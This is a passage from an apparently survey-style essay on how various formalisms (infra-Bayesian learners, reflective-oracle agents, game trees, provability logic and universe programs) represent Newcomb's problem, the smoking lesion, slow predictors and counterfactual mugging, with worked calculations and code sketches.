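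For the perfect transparent predictor, *Belief functions and decision theory* lets the set of distributions depend directly on the policy. This gives UDT's answer for every problem of this kind, but it reintroduces the dependence that the Nirvana construction was designed to avoid. Neither approach yet covers agents that forget their own past. The post also states that its analysis assumes the agent already has the right hypothesis, and it does not address whether an agent could learn it.

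### An infra-Bayesian learner in code

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner and tests it on Newcomb's problem, with prizes of $10 and $1 and an imperfect predictor that reads the agent's policy. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below. This is Lewis's threshold, (1 + r)/2, with r = 0.1.

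We can learn little about the encoding from this result. The agent passes its policy to the environment and already knows all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It has nothing to learn and no uncertainty over which to take a worst case, so it only has to calculate each policy's average payoff and pick the policy with the highest.

The worst-case rule matters more in another of their experiments. One of two slot machines pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in risky worlds the better machine sometimes costs the player 1,000. Aryal and colleagues measured regret, the shortfall from the expected reward of an agent that knew the true world. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 9.6. A Bayesian agent that started 99% sure the world was safe had a median regret of 609.6, while one with accurate odds matched the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99%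 of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate odds.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* keeps ordinary probabilities and has the agent predict its own actions as well as its observations. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a single distribution over both. After each observation and each action, the agent updates its beliefs about which universe it is in.

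Suppose such an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a similar agent, with Critch's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. It thinks each agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, but assigns 80% probability to universes in which they make the same move. If it cooperates, it expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.8, for an expected payoff of 1.6. If it defects, that probability falls to 0.2 and its expected payoff is 1.4. It therefore cooperates, and would do so whenever the probability of matching moves was above 75%. A value learner that plays a copy drawing from the same policy can settle only on defection.

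The agent doesn't need to see the other player's source code to form such beliefs. The paper's idealized agent gives simpler universes higher prior probability, and a universe is simpler to describe if one program accounts for both players. The agent therefore expects some similarity between itself and others from the start.

The agent's predictions are sure to become accurate only if the true universe is among its hypotheses. This is hard to ensure because the true universe contains the agent, which is usually more complex than any hypothesis it can consider. The variant of AIXI from the previous section has this problem because it considers only computable universes but isn't computable itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* solves the problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

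The paper proves that, when this condition is met, its agents come close to an equilibrium in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its moves correlate with the others'. These beliefs needn't be right about actions the agent never takes. An agent that always defects accurately predicts what happens when it defects, but gets no evidence about whether the other agent would have cooperated if it had cooperated itself.

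## Treating the predictor as a player in a game

In most models of Newcomb's problem, the predictor follows a fixed rule, which the analyst writes into a probability table or a line of code. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) notes that the literature on the problem generally doesn't treat the predictor as strategic. A player chooses between moves and cares about the outcome, so an analyst who makes the predictor a player has to specify what it wants, what it knows and who moves first.

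To stay close to the story, we can suppose that the predictor only wants to be right, and gets 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a mistaken one. Some authors instead make the predictor lose whatever the agent wins. Such a predictor would never fill box B, because leaving it empty saves $1,000,000 whichever choice she makes.

### Who commits first

In the first game, the agent commits to a choice, and the predictor sees her commitment before filling the boxes. Economists call this a Stackelberg game.

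```
Agent
├─ one box ── Predictor
│             ├─ fills box B       $1,000,000   right
│             └─ leaves it empty   $0           wrong
└─ both ───── Predictor
              ├─ fills box B       $1,001,000   wrong
              └─ leaves it empty   $1,000       right
```

The predictor matches whatever she has chosen, so she is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, and she takes one box.

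In the second game, the predictor moves first and the agent doesn't see its move.

```
Predictor
├─ fills box B ────── Agent
│                     ├─ one box   $1,000,000   right
│                     └─ both      $1,001,000   wrong
└─ leaves it empty ── Agent
                      ├─ one box   $0           wrong
                      └─ both      $1,000       right
```

The agent can't tell which of her two nodes she is at, so the nodes belong to one information set and she has to make the same choice at both. At either node, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking only box B. The predictor can work this out, so it leaves box B empty and she gets $1,000.

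The predictor is always right in both games, so a perfect record doesn't show which player committed first. An EDT agent might still take one box in the second game if she regards her choice as evidence of the prediction. Standard game theory rules this out by requiring each player to treat the other's strategy as fixed.

Simulation falls between the two games. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, one player can give up some payoff to learn the other's choice in advance, and the other doesn't know whether this has happened. Suppose simulating the agent reduces the predictor's payoff by 0.01. In one equilibrium, she takes one box 99% of the time, and the predictor simulates her in one game out of 1,000 and fills box B without simulating her in the rest. She then averages $1,000,000 from either choice, and the predictor averages 0.99 whether it simulates her or not. It correctly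 predicts all of her one-box choices but only 0.1% of her two-box choices, so Lewis's average of these two accuracies is 50.05%, exactly his threshold. In another equilibrium, the agent always takes both boxes and the predictor never simulates her.

The predictor's accuracy in this game depends on both players' choices, whereas in the original story it is given. The game therefore replaces the original question with one about which predictors would be worth building.

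### Fearful and Realist

Wolpert and Benford argue that the story leaves open which of two games the agent is playing. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. If D is the agent's choice and F the prediction, the joint probability of the two can be factorized in two ways:

Fearful: P(D, F) = P(F | D) × P(D)

Realist: P(D, F) = P(D | F) × P(F).

In Fearful's game, the predictor sets P(F | D), its accuracy for each choice, and the agent sets P(D). If the predictor is right with probability α whichever choice the agent makes, her expected payoffs are the same as an EDT agent's, so she should take one box with certainty if α is above 0.5005.

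In Realist's game, the predictor sets P(F) and the agent sets P(D | F). She doesn't see the prediction, so she has to choose with the same probabilities whatever the predictor predicted. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more for any P(F), so she should take both with certainty.

These are close to the two trees above. In a footnote, Wolpert and Benford say that conventional game theory could express Fearful's game only by letting the agent move first, which contradicts the story. They avoid this by having the players set probabilities instead of moving in a fixed order.

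### Why the two games cannot be combined

Wolpert and Benford treat a strategy as the set of all joint distributions compatible with what the player has fixed. They call a game proper if every combination of strategies leaves exactly one joint distribution. If some combination leaves none, the players can't choose independently, and the description of the game is contradictory.

| The agent can set | The predictor can set | Result |
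|---|---|---|
| Her part of either game | Its part of either game | Contradiction |
| P(D), as in Fearful's game | P(F), as in Realist's game | Realist's game again |
| P(D ∣ F), as in Realist's game | P(F ∣ D), as in Fearful's game | Contradiction |

To prove the contradiction in the last row, suppose the predictor sets its accuracy to some α above ½ and the agent takes both boxes with probability z.

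| | Agent takes both | Agent takes one |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted both | αz | (1 − α)(1 − z) |
| Predicted one | (1 − α)z | α(1 − z) |

Realist's agent chooses with the same probabilities whatever the prediction, so the ratio of the two entries must be the same in each row:

αz / [(1 − α)(1 − z)] = (1 − α)z / [α(1 − z)].

Unless z is 0 or 1, this reduces to α² = (1 − α)², so α = ½, which contradicts the assumption. For example, if the agent takes both boxes with probability ¾ whatever the prediction, the predictor can't always be right.

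The exception for z = 0 and z = 1 matters because the agent must make a definite choice in most versions of the story. If she always takes one box, her choice is independent of the prediction, whatever the predictor's accuracy. Wolpert and Benford acknowledge this and say that she should take one box in such a game.

The first combination fails even for her. If the predictor is accurate, her choice determines the probability that it fills box B, but in Realist's game the predictor sets that probability without regard to her choice. One-boxers and two-boxers already disagree about whether she may treat the box's contents as depending on her choice, so the proof makes their disagreement precise without settling it. *Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma* offers a correction to the formal proof but agrees that the story doesn't give enough causal information to determine the probabilities.

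### What Wolpert and Benford claim to have resolved

Wolpert and Benford conclude that there is no paradox. Once someone specifies the game, the best choice is clear, and maximizing expected utility never conflicts with dominance. They also call the predictor's accuracy "a red herring", because the contradiction arises for any accuracy α above ½, and they call the payoffs irrelevant, because the proof doesn't involve money.

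Accuracy and payoffs don't affect whether the games can be combined, but they do affect the agent's choice. In Fearful's game, an agent facing a predictor with 50.01% accuracy should take both boxes. If box A held $100 instead of $1,000, she should take only one, because the accuracy needed to justify that choice would fall to 50.005%.

Wolpert and Benford's last claim is that nothing changes if the "prediction" comes after the choice. In that case, Fearful worries that the predictor can observe her choice, and Realist assumes that she can hide it completely. But the order matters to a CDT agent. If the predictor observes her choice before filling the box, her choice causes the contents, so she takes one box. Wolpert and Benford deliberately avoid the concept of causation, so their model can't represent her reason for treating the two orders differently.

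### A common cause, and a skilled predictor

One reply is that the story fits neither game, because the choice and the prediction have a common cause, which is the agent's disposition in the causal graph drawn earlier. The prediction is then 99% accurate for each choice, as Fearful assumes, and intervening on the choice does not change the prediction, as Realist assumes. Both assumptions can hold because the choice is independent of the prediction only after the intervention.

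Wolpert and Benford could answer that this graph still doesn't specify what the agent sets. If she sets her act, the result is Realist's game. If she sets her disposition, the prediction changes with it, as in Fearful's game. This is a fair defence, but it means the missing information is about what a choice controls, not about the probabilities in the story.

People who agree that the choice and the prediction share a common cause can still disagree about what to choose. Viger, Hoefer and Viger compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball has left. They argue that a rational person's choice has to fit with her other psychological states over time, and that this links the choice to the prediction through a common cause. They conclude that the standard argument for two-boxing is mistaken. A CDT agent could accept the same causal graph and still take both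 boxes.

Neal objects to the second game itself. If the choice and the prediction are independent, the predictor has no skill, and its skill is the defining feature of the problem. He points out that the prediction can depend on the choice probabilistically without depending on it causally. CDT's argument for two-boxing needs only causal independence.

Neal's reply seems right. Realist is a two-boxer who denies that her choice is correlated with the prediction, but most two-boxers accept the correlation and deny that it should guide their choice. The standard two-boxer is playing neither of Wolpert and Benford's games, which replace the original question with two easier ones.

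### Trees in which the agent cannot tell whether she is real

If the predictor simulates the agent, an analyst can treat the simulated choice as one of the agent's own moves. *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (Slepnev, 2014) uses game trees with one player, who may pass through several nodes she can't tell apart. The tree gives a utility for each ending and probabilities for any chance events. The solution is the strategy with the highest expected utility over the whole tree.

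For Newcomb's problem, the first node is the simulated choice, which determines whether box B is full. The second is the real choice. Both belong to one information set, so the agent uses the same probability p of taking one box at each. If she randomizes independently at the two nodes, she expects

$1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p).

This is highest at p = 1, so she takes one box. In Neal's treatment of simulation, a CDT agent needs a probability that she is the simulation. Analyzing the game tree doesn't require that probability, because the analysis evaluates her strategy as a whole rather than her choice at a particular node.

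The analyst still has to decide how the agent can randomize. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, Scott Garrabrant describes a predictor that simulates an agent and puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes it predicts the agent won't pick. If the agent can toss a fresh coin at each node, the real and simulated choices differ half the time, and the agent then wins the dollar. If the agent randomizes once for the whole game, the two choices always match and it never wins. Game theorists call the first kind of strategy behavioural and the second mixed. Garrabrant considers it an empirical question which kind an agent can use.

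These trees answer the original question for one kind of predictor, provided the agent can't tell that she is real rather than simulated and chooses the best strategy for the whole tree, as UDT recommends. A CDT agent who knows that she is real and that the simulation is over would reject the tree as a description of her situation. Slepnev also notes that such trees can't represent problems that depend on logical uncertainty, where an agent doesn't yet know what follows from the facts she has.

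### A predictor with more information than the agent

In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) asks how much more the predictor must know about the agent than she knows about herself. He separates the part of the agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides, so that she can be uncertain about her own choice. Let p be the probability she assigns to taking one box.

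The predictor shares her prior beliefs and has all her information plus some of its own. It assigns probability ω to her taking one box, then tosses a biased coin that fills box B with probability ω. She doesn't know ω but expects it to be p on average, with variance σ².

1. Given ω, her choice and the coin toss are independent. The probability that she takes one box and finds it full is therefore the average of ω², which is p² + σ².
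2. Dividing by p gives the probability that the box is full if she takes only that box, p + σ²/p.
3. A similar calculation gives the probability that it is full if she takes both, p − σ²/(1 − p).
4. The difference between the two is σ²/[p(1 − p)].

If the small prize is r and the large one R, the expected payoff of one-boxing is at least as high as that of two-boxing if and only if

r/R ≤ σ²/[p(1 − p)].

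Suppose p is ½ and the agent thinks ω is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Then σ² is 0.16 and the right-hand side is 0.64. One-boxing is worth $820,000 and two-boxing $181,000. With the usual prizes and the same p, the condition only requires the agent's standard deviation for ω to be about 1.6 percentage points.

If the predictor knows no more than she does, σ² is zero and two-boxing is better, even if its predictions are usually correct. Suppose she is 99% sure that she will take one box, and the predictor, with no further information, fills the box 99% of the time. Its prediction then matches her choice in about 98% of cases, but the box is equally likely to be full whichever choice she makes.

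Hoang's condition is equivalent to Lewis's threshold, because the average of the predictor's two accuracies is ½ + σ²/[2p(1 − p)]. It adds an account of where the accuracy comes from, but it applies only to a predictor that randomizes in this way and has all the agent's information. Hoang leaves open what happens if the agent and the predictor each know things the other doesn't.

Hoang conditions on the choice instead of using the do-operator, although he calls his comparisons counterfactual. His theorem therefore shows only when an EDT agent should take one box. It gives a CDT agent no reason to condition on her choice.

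### Players who assume that others foresee their moves

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) extends one-boxing to whole games. Its players assume that if they had moved differently, the earlier players would have foreseen it and responded, so they don't treat each other's strategies as fixed. In one example, Peter first decides whether to trust Mary.

| Moves | Peter gets | Mary gets |
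|---|---|---|
| Peter doesn't trust Mary | 0 | 0 |
| Peter trusts her, she cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| Peter trusts her, she betrays him | −1 | 2 |

Standard game theory works backwards from the end of the game. Mary would betray Peter to get 2 instead of 1, so he doesn't trust her and both get 0. Fourny and colleagues start from the beginning and eliminate outcomes that couldn't occur if everyone foresaw them.

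1. Suppose both players foresee that Mary will betray Peter. Peter would then refuse to trust her and get 0 instead of −1, so the betrayal would never happen. They eliminate this outcome.
2. Peter now compares 0 for not trusting Mary with 1 for trusting her, and trusts her.
3. Cooperation is the only outcome left for Mary, so she cooperates and both get 1.

For games with more moves, they apply two rules repeatedly. The first eliminates an outcome if a player on the way to it could switch to a move whose remaining outcomes are all better for her than that outcome. Under the second, a player makes a move if every outcome that could follow it is better for her than every outcome that could follow her other moves. They prove that this leaves exactly one outcome in any finite game in which players see all earlier moves, nothing happens by chance and no player is indifferent between two outcomes.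 No other outcome is better for every player than the one that remains.

Mary is in much the same position as the agent in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. She can see that Peter has trusted her, as the agent can see that box B is full, and she could gain by betraying him. The method assumes that she won't, because Peter would have foreseen it. A two-boxer would say that Peter has already moved, so Mary loses nothing by betraying him. If Mary reasons this way and Peter wrongly expects her to cooperate, he gets −1.

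In the original Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't see the predictor's move, so these rules don't apply directly. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny 2017) extends the approach to games in which the players choose without seeing each other's moves. *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (Fourny 2018) expresses the assumption in terms of possible worlds, with players who are rational and know each other's strategies in every world, including those where somebody moves differently.

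Two-boxers reject that assumption. They can agree that the predictor is right while holding that it would have been wrong if the agent had chosen differently. Fourny and colleagues accept that both views are rational and do not argue that an agent ought to take one box. They instead study what happens when every player is already a one-boxer and knows that the others are too.

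## Cases the formalisms do not capture

Most of the formalisms so far can represent some version of Newcomb's problem. Other test cases fit less well because they depend on something the formalisms leave out, such as how long the agent thinks or how well it knows its own preferences.

### A lesion that never calls the agent

The smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem can share a causal graph, but their universe programs differ, because the predictor calls the agent and the lesion doesn't:

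```
def U():
    lesion = chance(0.5)
    health = 0 if lesion else 1000000
    return health + 1000 if A() == "smoke" else health
```

In this program version of the Smoking Lesion, the lesion always causes cancer. Smoking pays $501,000 on average and abstaining pays $500,000, so EDT, CDT and FDT agents all smoke. But the program omits the correlation between the lesion and smoking, because A() is a fixed procedure that returns the same answer with or without the lesion. Either everyone who runs it smokes or nobody does. To include the correlation, the analyst has to explain how a gene could correlate with the output of a fixed procedure.

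The lesion might override the agent's decision, so that some people who have it smoke regardless of what A() returns. This restores the correlation between the lesion and smoking, but only through behaviour that nobody chose, and the output of A() is still no evidence about the lesion.

It is more natural to let the lesion change the agent's input, as the tickle defence does:

```
def U():
    lesion = chance(0.5)
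    craving = lesion
    health = 0 if lesion else 1000000
    pleasure = 1000 if craving else -1000
    return health + pleasure if A(craving) == "smoke" else health
```

An agent following the single procedure "smoke if you feel the craving" now smokes in exactly the runs where she has the lesion, as the story requires. An EDT agent who feels the craving already knows she has the lesion, so she smokes, as a CDT agent would. *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, written by a critic of EDT, suggests that EDT's critics should look for a different example.

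The defence works only if the agent can observe whatever carries the lesion's influence. Soares and Fallenstein offer evidential blackmail as a case it doesn't cover, because the link between paying and the scandal comes from the researcher's rule for sending messages, not from a desire the agent could notice in itself.

### Robots that do not know what they like

Demski thinks the original Smoking Lesion story is ill-posed. It assumes that people with the lesion smoke more, but EDT agents who know the story abstain whether or not they have the lesion. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), he fixes the problem by removing the agent's self-knowledge.

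His agents are robots with two modules. One holds the robot's beliefs, and the other uses those beliefs and a utility function to choose an action. The belief module has no access to the utility function or the other module's workings, so the robot can't notice a craving to smoke. Half of the robots, the smoke-lovers, value smoking at 10 and the rest value it at −1. All of them value their own destruction at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes.

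A CDT smoke-lover puts its chance of destruction at 50% whatever it does. Smoking is worth −40 and abstaining −50, so it smokes.

What an EDT smoke-lover does depends on the other robots. Demski supposes that every robot acts at random with a tiny probability ε, so that both actions occur. If robots smoked only at random, smoking would not be evidence of being a smoke-lover, and smoke-lovers would start to smoke. If all smoke-lovers smoked and the others didn't, smoking would mean certain destruction, and smoke-lovers would stop. A reader calculated that in equilibrium smoke-lovers smoke with probability 1.5ε, so smoking raises a robot's probability of being a smoke-lover from 50% to 60%, and both actions are worth −50. Almost every smoke-lover therefore abstains, even though abstaining doesn't protect it from the hunter.

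Demski says updateless reasoning doesn't help, because even a newly built robot has a utility function it doesn't know. He grants that this is a bad way to design an agent but doesn't think the situation is unrealistic for AI systems or for people who don't fully know their own values.

Another reader modified the example to argue against CDT. In this version, a smoke-lover doesn't mind being destroyed. It gains 10 from smoking but then falls ill and loses 100, unless the hunter destroys it first. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers would smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter is coming and it will gain 10 without falling ill. A CDT smoke-lover assigns a 50% chance to surviving and falling ill, so it values smoking at −40 and abstains. The hunter destroys every smoke-lover, so the EDT agent does better. A third reader defended the CDT agent, arguing that abstaining is sensible given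 what it knows.

The reader who proposed this case attributed the problem to an inconsistency in the robots' calculation. A smoke-lover allows for the possibility that it isn't one, but still values that possibility by a smoke-lover's preferences. If it instead used the preferences it would have in each case, all robots would get the same figures, and their choices would not show which robots are smoke-lovers. In Demski's original example, smoking would then be worth −45.5 and abstaining −50, so every robot would smoke, including those that dislike it.

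Demski replied with a rule for choices between two actions. The robot updates on taking an action, then calculates how much better that action is than the alternative, keeping the updated beliefs fixed. It takes the action with the larger gain. In the original example, smoking gains 10 and abstaining gains −10, so the smoke-lover smokes. Demski says the rule also makes the smoke-lover smoke in the reversed example, where he puts the gain from abstaining at 0. His formula seems to give 90 instead, because a robot that takes abstaining as a sign that it will survive values smoking at −90. If so, the smoke-lover would abstain, and the rule would repair only one of the two examples. Demski found the rule too ad hoc.

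*Decision Theory Without Luminosity* is more hopeful about such ignorance. It shows how a decision theory can make an agent act in accordance with facts she is uncertain about, and uses this to modify both EDT and CDT. Demski's robots do something similar when they act on a utility function they don't know.

### A predictor slower than the agent

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem can afford to run the agent for only N steps, and predicts two-boxing if the agent hasn't finished by then:

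```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    guess = run(A, steps=N)
    box2 = 1000000 if guess == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

An agent that returns 1 immediately gets the million, but an agent that returns 1 after N + 1 steps gets nothing. The payoff depends on how long the agent takes to answer, so the problem is unfair in the formal sense unless running time counts as part of the action.

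An unlimited oracle hides this difference. Slepnev's oracle agent runs for only a few short steps because the oracle answers the hard mathematical questions immediately. A predictor that can also consult the oracle finishes simulating the agent well within N steps, unless N is tiny. The agent can prove this, so it takes one box. Provability logic also hides the difference, because □p means only that a proof of p exists, of any length.

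Without an oracle, an agent that searches for proofs may be too slow. Suppose N is a large number with no description shorter than its digits. A proof about U has to contain the text of U, including N, so the proof is longer than N's digits. There are at least N strings of that length, and an agent that searches all of them takes more than N steps. If N has a short definition, such as a tower of exponents, the proof can also be short. An agent that tries short proofs first, and can prove a limit on its own running time, may then finish early enough to get the million.

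The philosopher Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent, while the agent can fully simulate the predictor. Extra computing power then seems to hurt the agent, because it works out the prediction, treats it as settled and takes both boxes, as the predictor expected. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* models this by giving one side a longer search and the other stronger axioms.

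| Agent | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Searches short proofs in ZFC | Searches all proofs in PA | One box, $1,000,000 |
| Searches all proofs in PA | Searches short proofs in ZFC | Both boxes, $1,000 |

In the top row, the agent's search is finite, so PA can prove what the agent does. ZFC proves that PA is sound. The agent can therefore prove that box B is full if and only if it takes one box.

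In the bottom row, the agent can follow the predictor's finite search to the end. If the predictor has filled box B, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and if not, that it yields $1,000. It takes both in either case. The predictor proves this and leaves box B empty. A commenter on the post argues that two-boxing may be correct here, because the agent's axioms don't imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter still worries that the agent can prove that one-boxing yields nothing, but not that it yields $1,000,000.

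Commenters on *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* disagree about whether a decision theory should have to solve such cases. One commenter, evidently Slepnev, lists three classes of fair problems for UDT: single-player game trees, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. Drescher's problem doesn't translate into any of them, and the commenter knows of no suitable class for programs without oracles.

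Another commenter suggests treating the problem as one of a long series. The predictor is then a logical inductor, a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It learns from earlier games what agents with a given policy do, so their source code no longer matters. This repair does not work for a story with a single game, because it requires enough games for the predictor to learn from and an agent that cares about later ones.

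### Two programs that are not alike

A comment in the same discussion traces Drescher's problem to a bargaining game. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. One player is a human, and the other is an agent that can simulate her. She writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1, its best response.

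Another reason this game is hard to formalize is that the players are different programs. In the dilemma against a copy, an agent can prove that the other player makes the same move, and so derive its own payoff. When the programs differ, such a proof may not exist.

A small difference is enough. Suppose two programs, A and B, both run modal UDT in a prisoner's dilemma with Critch's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If both check cooperation first, PA proves that they make the same move, and they cooperate. Now suppose A checks cooperation first and B checks defection first.

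| World | A's move | B's move | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperate | defect | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | defect | defect | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | defect | cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperate | cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| 4 and above | default | default | depends on defaults | depends on defaults |

By world 4, each move by each program has led to two different payoffs at lower worlds, so neither move provably implies any particular outcome. Both programs therefore cooperate or defect by default, and the default does not depend on the payoffs.

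Slepnev's oracle agent gives up when it can't prove a payoff for every action. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a reader suggested assigning zero to any action without a provable payoff. Slepnev agreed that the program would run, but was reluctant to call its choice optimal. In the example above, both moves would be worth zero, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

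According to the same comments, games between different algorithms are moderately difficult, games with different payoffs are very difficult, and the solutions known at the time worked only because they favoured one outcome in advance. This is still true of FairBot, since its code specifies mutual cooperation as the outcome to prove. That is reasonable in a prisoner's dilemma, but in the bargaining game the players disagree about which outcome to specify.

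Some programmers avoid proofs. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, recalls a prisoner's dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other's code. Many entrants cooperated with any program whose code contained a particular string, which was supposed to mean that the program would cooperate in return. Filan doubts this makes sense, since a string doesn't commit a program to anything. But he thinks simple textual tricks can be better than nothing when a program can do little computation on its opponent's code.

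### A bet on a digit of pi

In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays her $10,000 only if she would have paid on tails. An agent who has seen tails gains nothing by paying. A UDT agent pays anyway, because before the toss the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

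*The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* encodes a version of the problem with smaller sums as two programs, one for each side of the coin. In one program the agent decides whether to pay $10, and in the other the predictor consults that decision and pays $100 if the agent would pay. The agent maximizes the total over both programs, so it pays. This encoding also works in provability logic.

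The difficulty begins when a mathematical fact replaces the coin. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* uses the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, with "even" in place of tails:

```
def U():
    if pi_digit(10000) % 2 == 0:
        return -100 if A() == "pay" else 0
    else:
        return 10000 if A() == "pay" else 0
```

An agent that searches for proofs can prove from the code that the digit is 8. It then proves that paying yields −$100 and refusing yields $0, so it refuses. The other branch never runs, and nothing in the program represents the time when the agent didn't know the digit.

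The post solves this by having the predictor edit the agent's code. Suppose an agent pays only if the next digit, which is 5, is odd. The predictor finds the expression in the agent's code that tests whether the digit is odd, replaces it with "false", and runs the result. The altered agent refuses to pay, so the real agent doesn't get the $10,000.

To change a fact in the code, the predictor has to find the place that represents it. The code might be too obscure for that, or the fact might affect too much of it. A reader asks what the predictor should do if the bet is about whether 1 is even. He argues that such questions have no objective answer, because the result depends on how the predictor edits the code. There is an objective answer if the predictor instead *tells* a simulated agent that the digit is even, since anyone can run the agent on that input and see what it does.

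Another suggestion in the comments treats the agent as uncertain about its own source code. When the agent calculates that the digit is even, the digit may be even, or the agent may be an altered copy inside the predictor. It can't tell which, so it pays, as it would if it didn't know the digit.

A different repair gives the agent a prior over mathematical claims. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* proposes that the agent inherit this prior from its creators, who couldn't calculate the digit. If the prior gives "even" a probability of ½, paying has an expected value of $4,950, as with the coin. But if the agent is offered an ordinary bet on the digit, it should calculate the digit before betting.

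An ordinary probability distribution can't serve as this prior, because the laws of probability give logically equivalent statements the same probability. Given the axioms of arithmetic, "the 10,000th digit is even" is equivalent to a trivial truth, so any distribution that is certain of the axioms is also certain of the digit. The notes suggest instead a distribution over theories whose inconsistency the creators haven't yet discovered.

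Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano worked on such priors, which led to the algorithm known as UDT 1.5. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* replaces that algorithm's prior with one meant to work better with UDT as the agent learns more mathematics. Both proposals still require choosing a starting point. With a prior from before anyone knew that 1 is odd, the agent would pay in the reader's absurd example too.

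*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* connects these bets to the slow predictor. A powerful agent may meet a weak one that will cooperate only if it can see, by simple reasoning, that the powerful agent won't betray it. If the powerful agent simulates the weak one and finds that it will defect, the powerful agent has no reason to cooperate. The post suggests that both would do better if the powerful agent deferred to its own early, simple beliefs about mathematics. Deferring to those beliefs would also make the powerful agent pay in the bet on pi.

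### Noisy predictors and random choices

Plain provability logic can't express a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Its formulas are either true or false, and against such a predictor "one-boxing implies $1,000,000" is false. Every other statement that one-boxing implies a particular payoff is also false, so modal UDT would have no such implication to base its choice on.

The analyst can avoid this by calculating the averages first. The problem then has two outcomes, "an average of $990,000" if the agent takes one box and "an average of $11,000" if it takes both. Modal UDT proves both implications and takes one box. But the logic no longer represents the predictor's errors, and the analyst has assumed that those errors are independent of how the agent reasons.

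An analyst can also model random choices by treating each option on a finite list of probabilities, such as "one-box with probability 0.9", as a separate action. The predictor then needs a rule for each action, and the logic still does not represent the coin toss itself.

Some proposals use randomness to give the agent evidence about actions it wouldn't otherwise take. Soares and Fallenstein show how this can mislead an EDT agent. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take a bad action, and takes the best one only if cosmic rays have damaged its circuits. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent believes that it is damaged and that it would pay a significant sum for a reset. It may therefore rate the bad action higher.

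*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes another problem, this one for an EDT agent that gets its probabilities from a logical inductor and occasionally acts at random. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it.

1. The agent starts by cooperating, and so does the opponent.
2. Now and then the agent defects at random. The opponent can't foresee this and still cooperates, so defecting pays.
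3. The agent learns to defect more often.
4. The opponent comes to expect this and defects as well, but the agent continues to treat the opponent's move as independent of its own.

The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is no more powerful than the agent. Only a stronger predictor could foresee the random choices and so restore the correlation.

A reader commenting on *A closer look at program based UDT* (agilecaveman, 2015) suggested replacing the halting oracle with a reflective oracle, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* used ten years later. Agents with a reflective oracle can represent noise directly, but they lose the simple calculations that make provability logic useful.

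### Which formalism can state which case

The table shows whether a formalism can express each case, not whether an agent can solve it. "Added" means the analyst has to supply something the story leaves open, such as a goal for the predictor or a coin toss in place of the unknown digit.

| Case | Causal graph | Universe program | Provability logic | Probabilistic program | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
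| Newcomb, perfect predictor | direct | direct | direct | direct | added |
| Smoking lesion | direct | added | added | direct | added |
| Predictor slower than the agent | added | direct, without an oracle | not stated | added | added |
| Different programs as players | added | direct | direct | added | direct |
| Bet on a digit of pi | added | added | added | added | added |
| Noisy predictor or random choices | direct | added | added | direct | direct |
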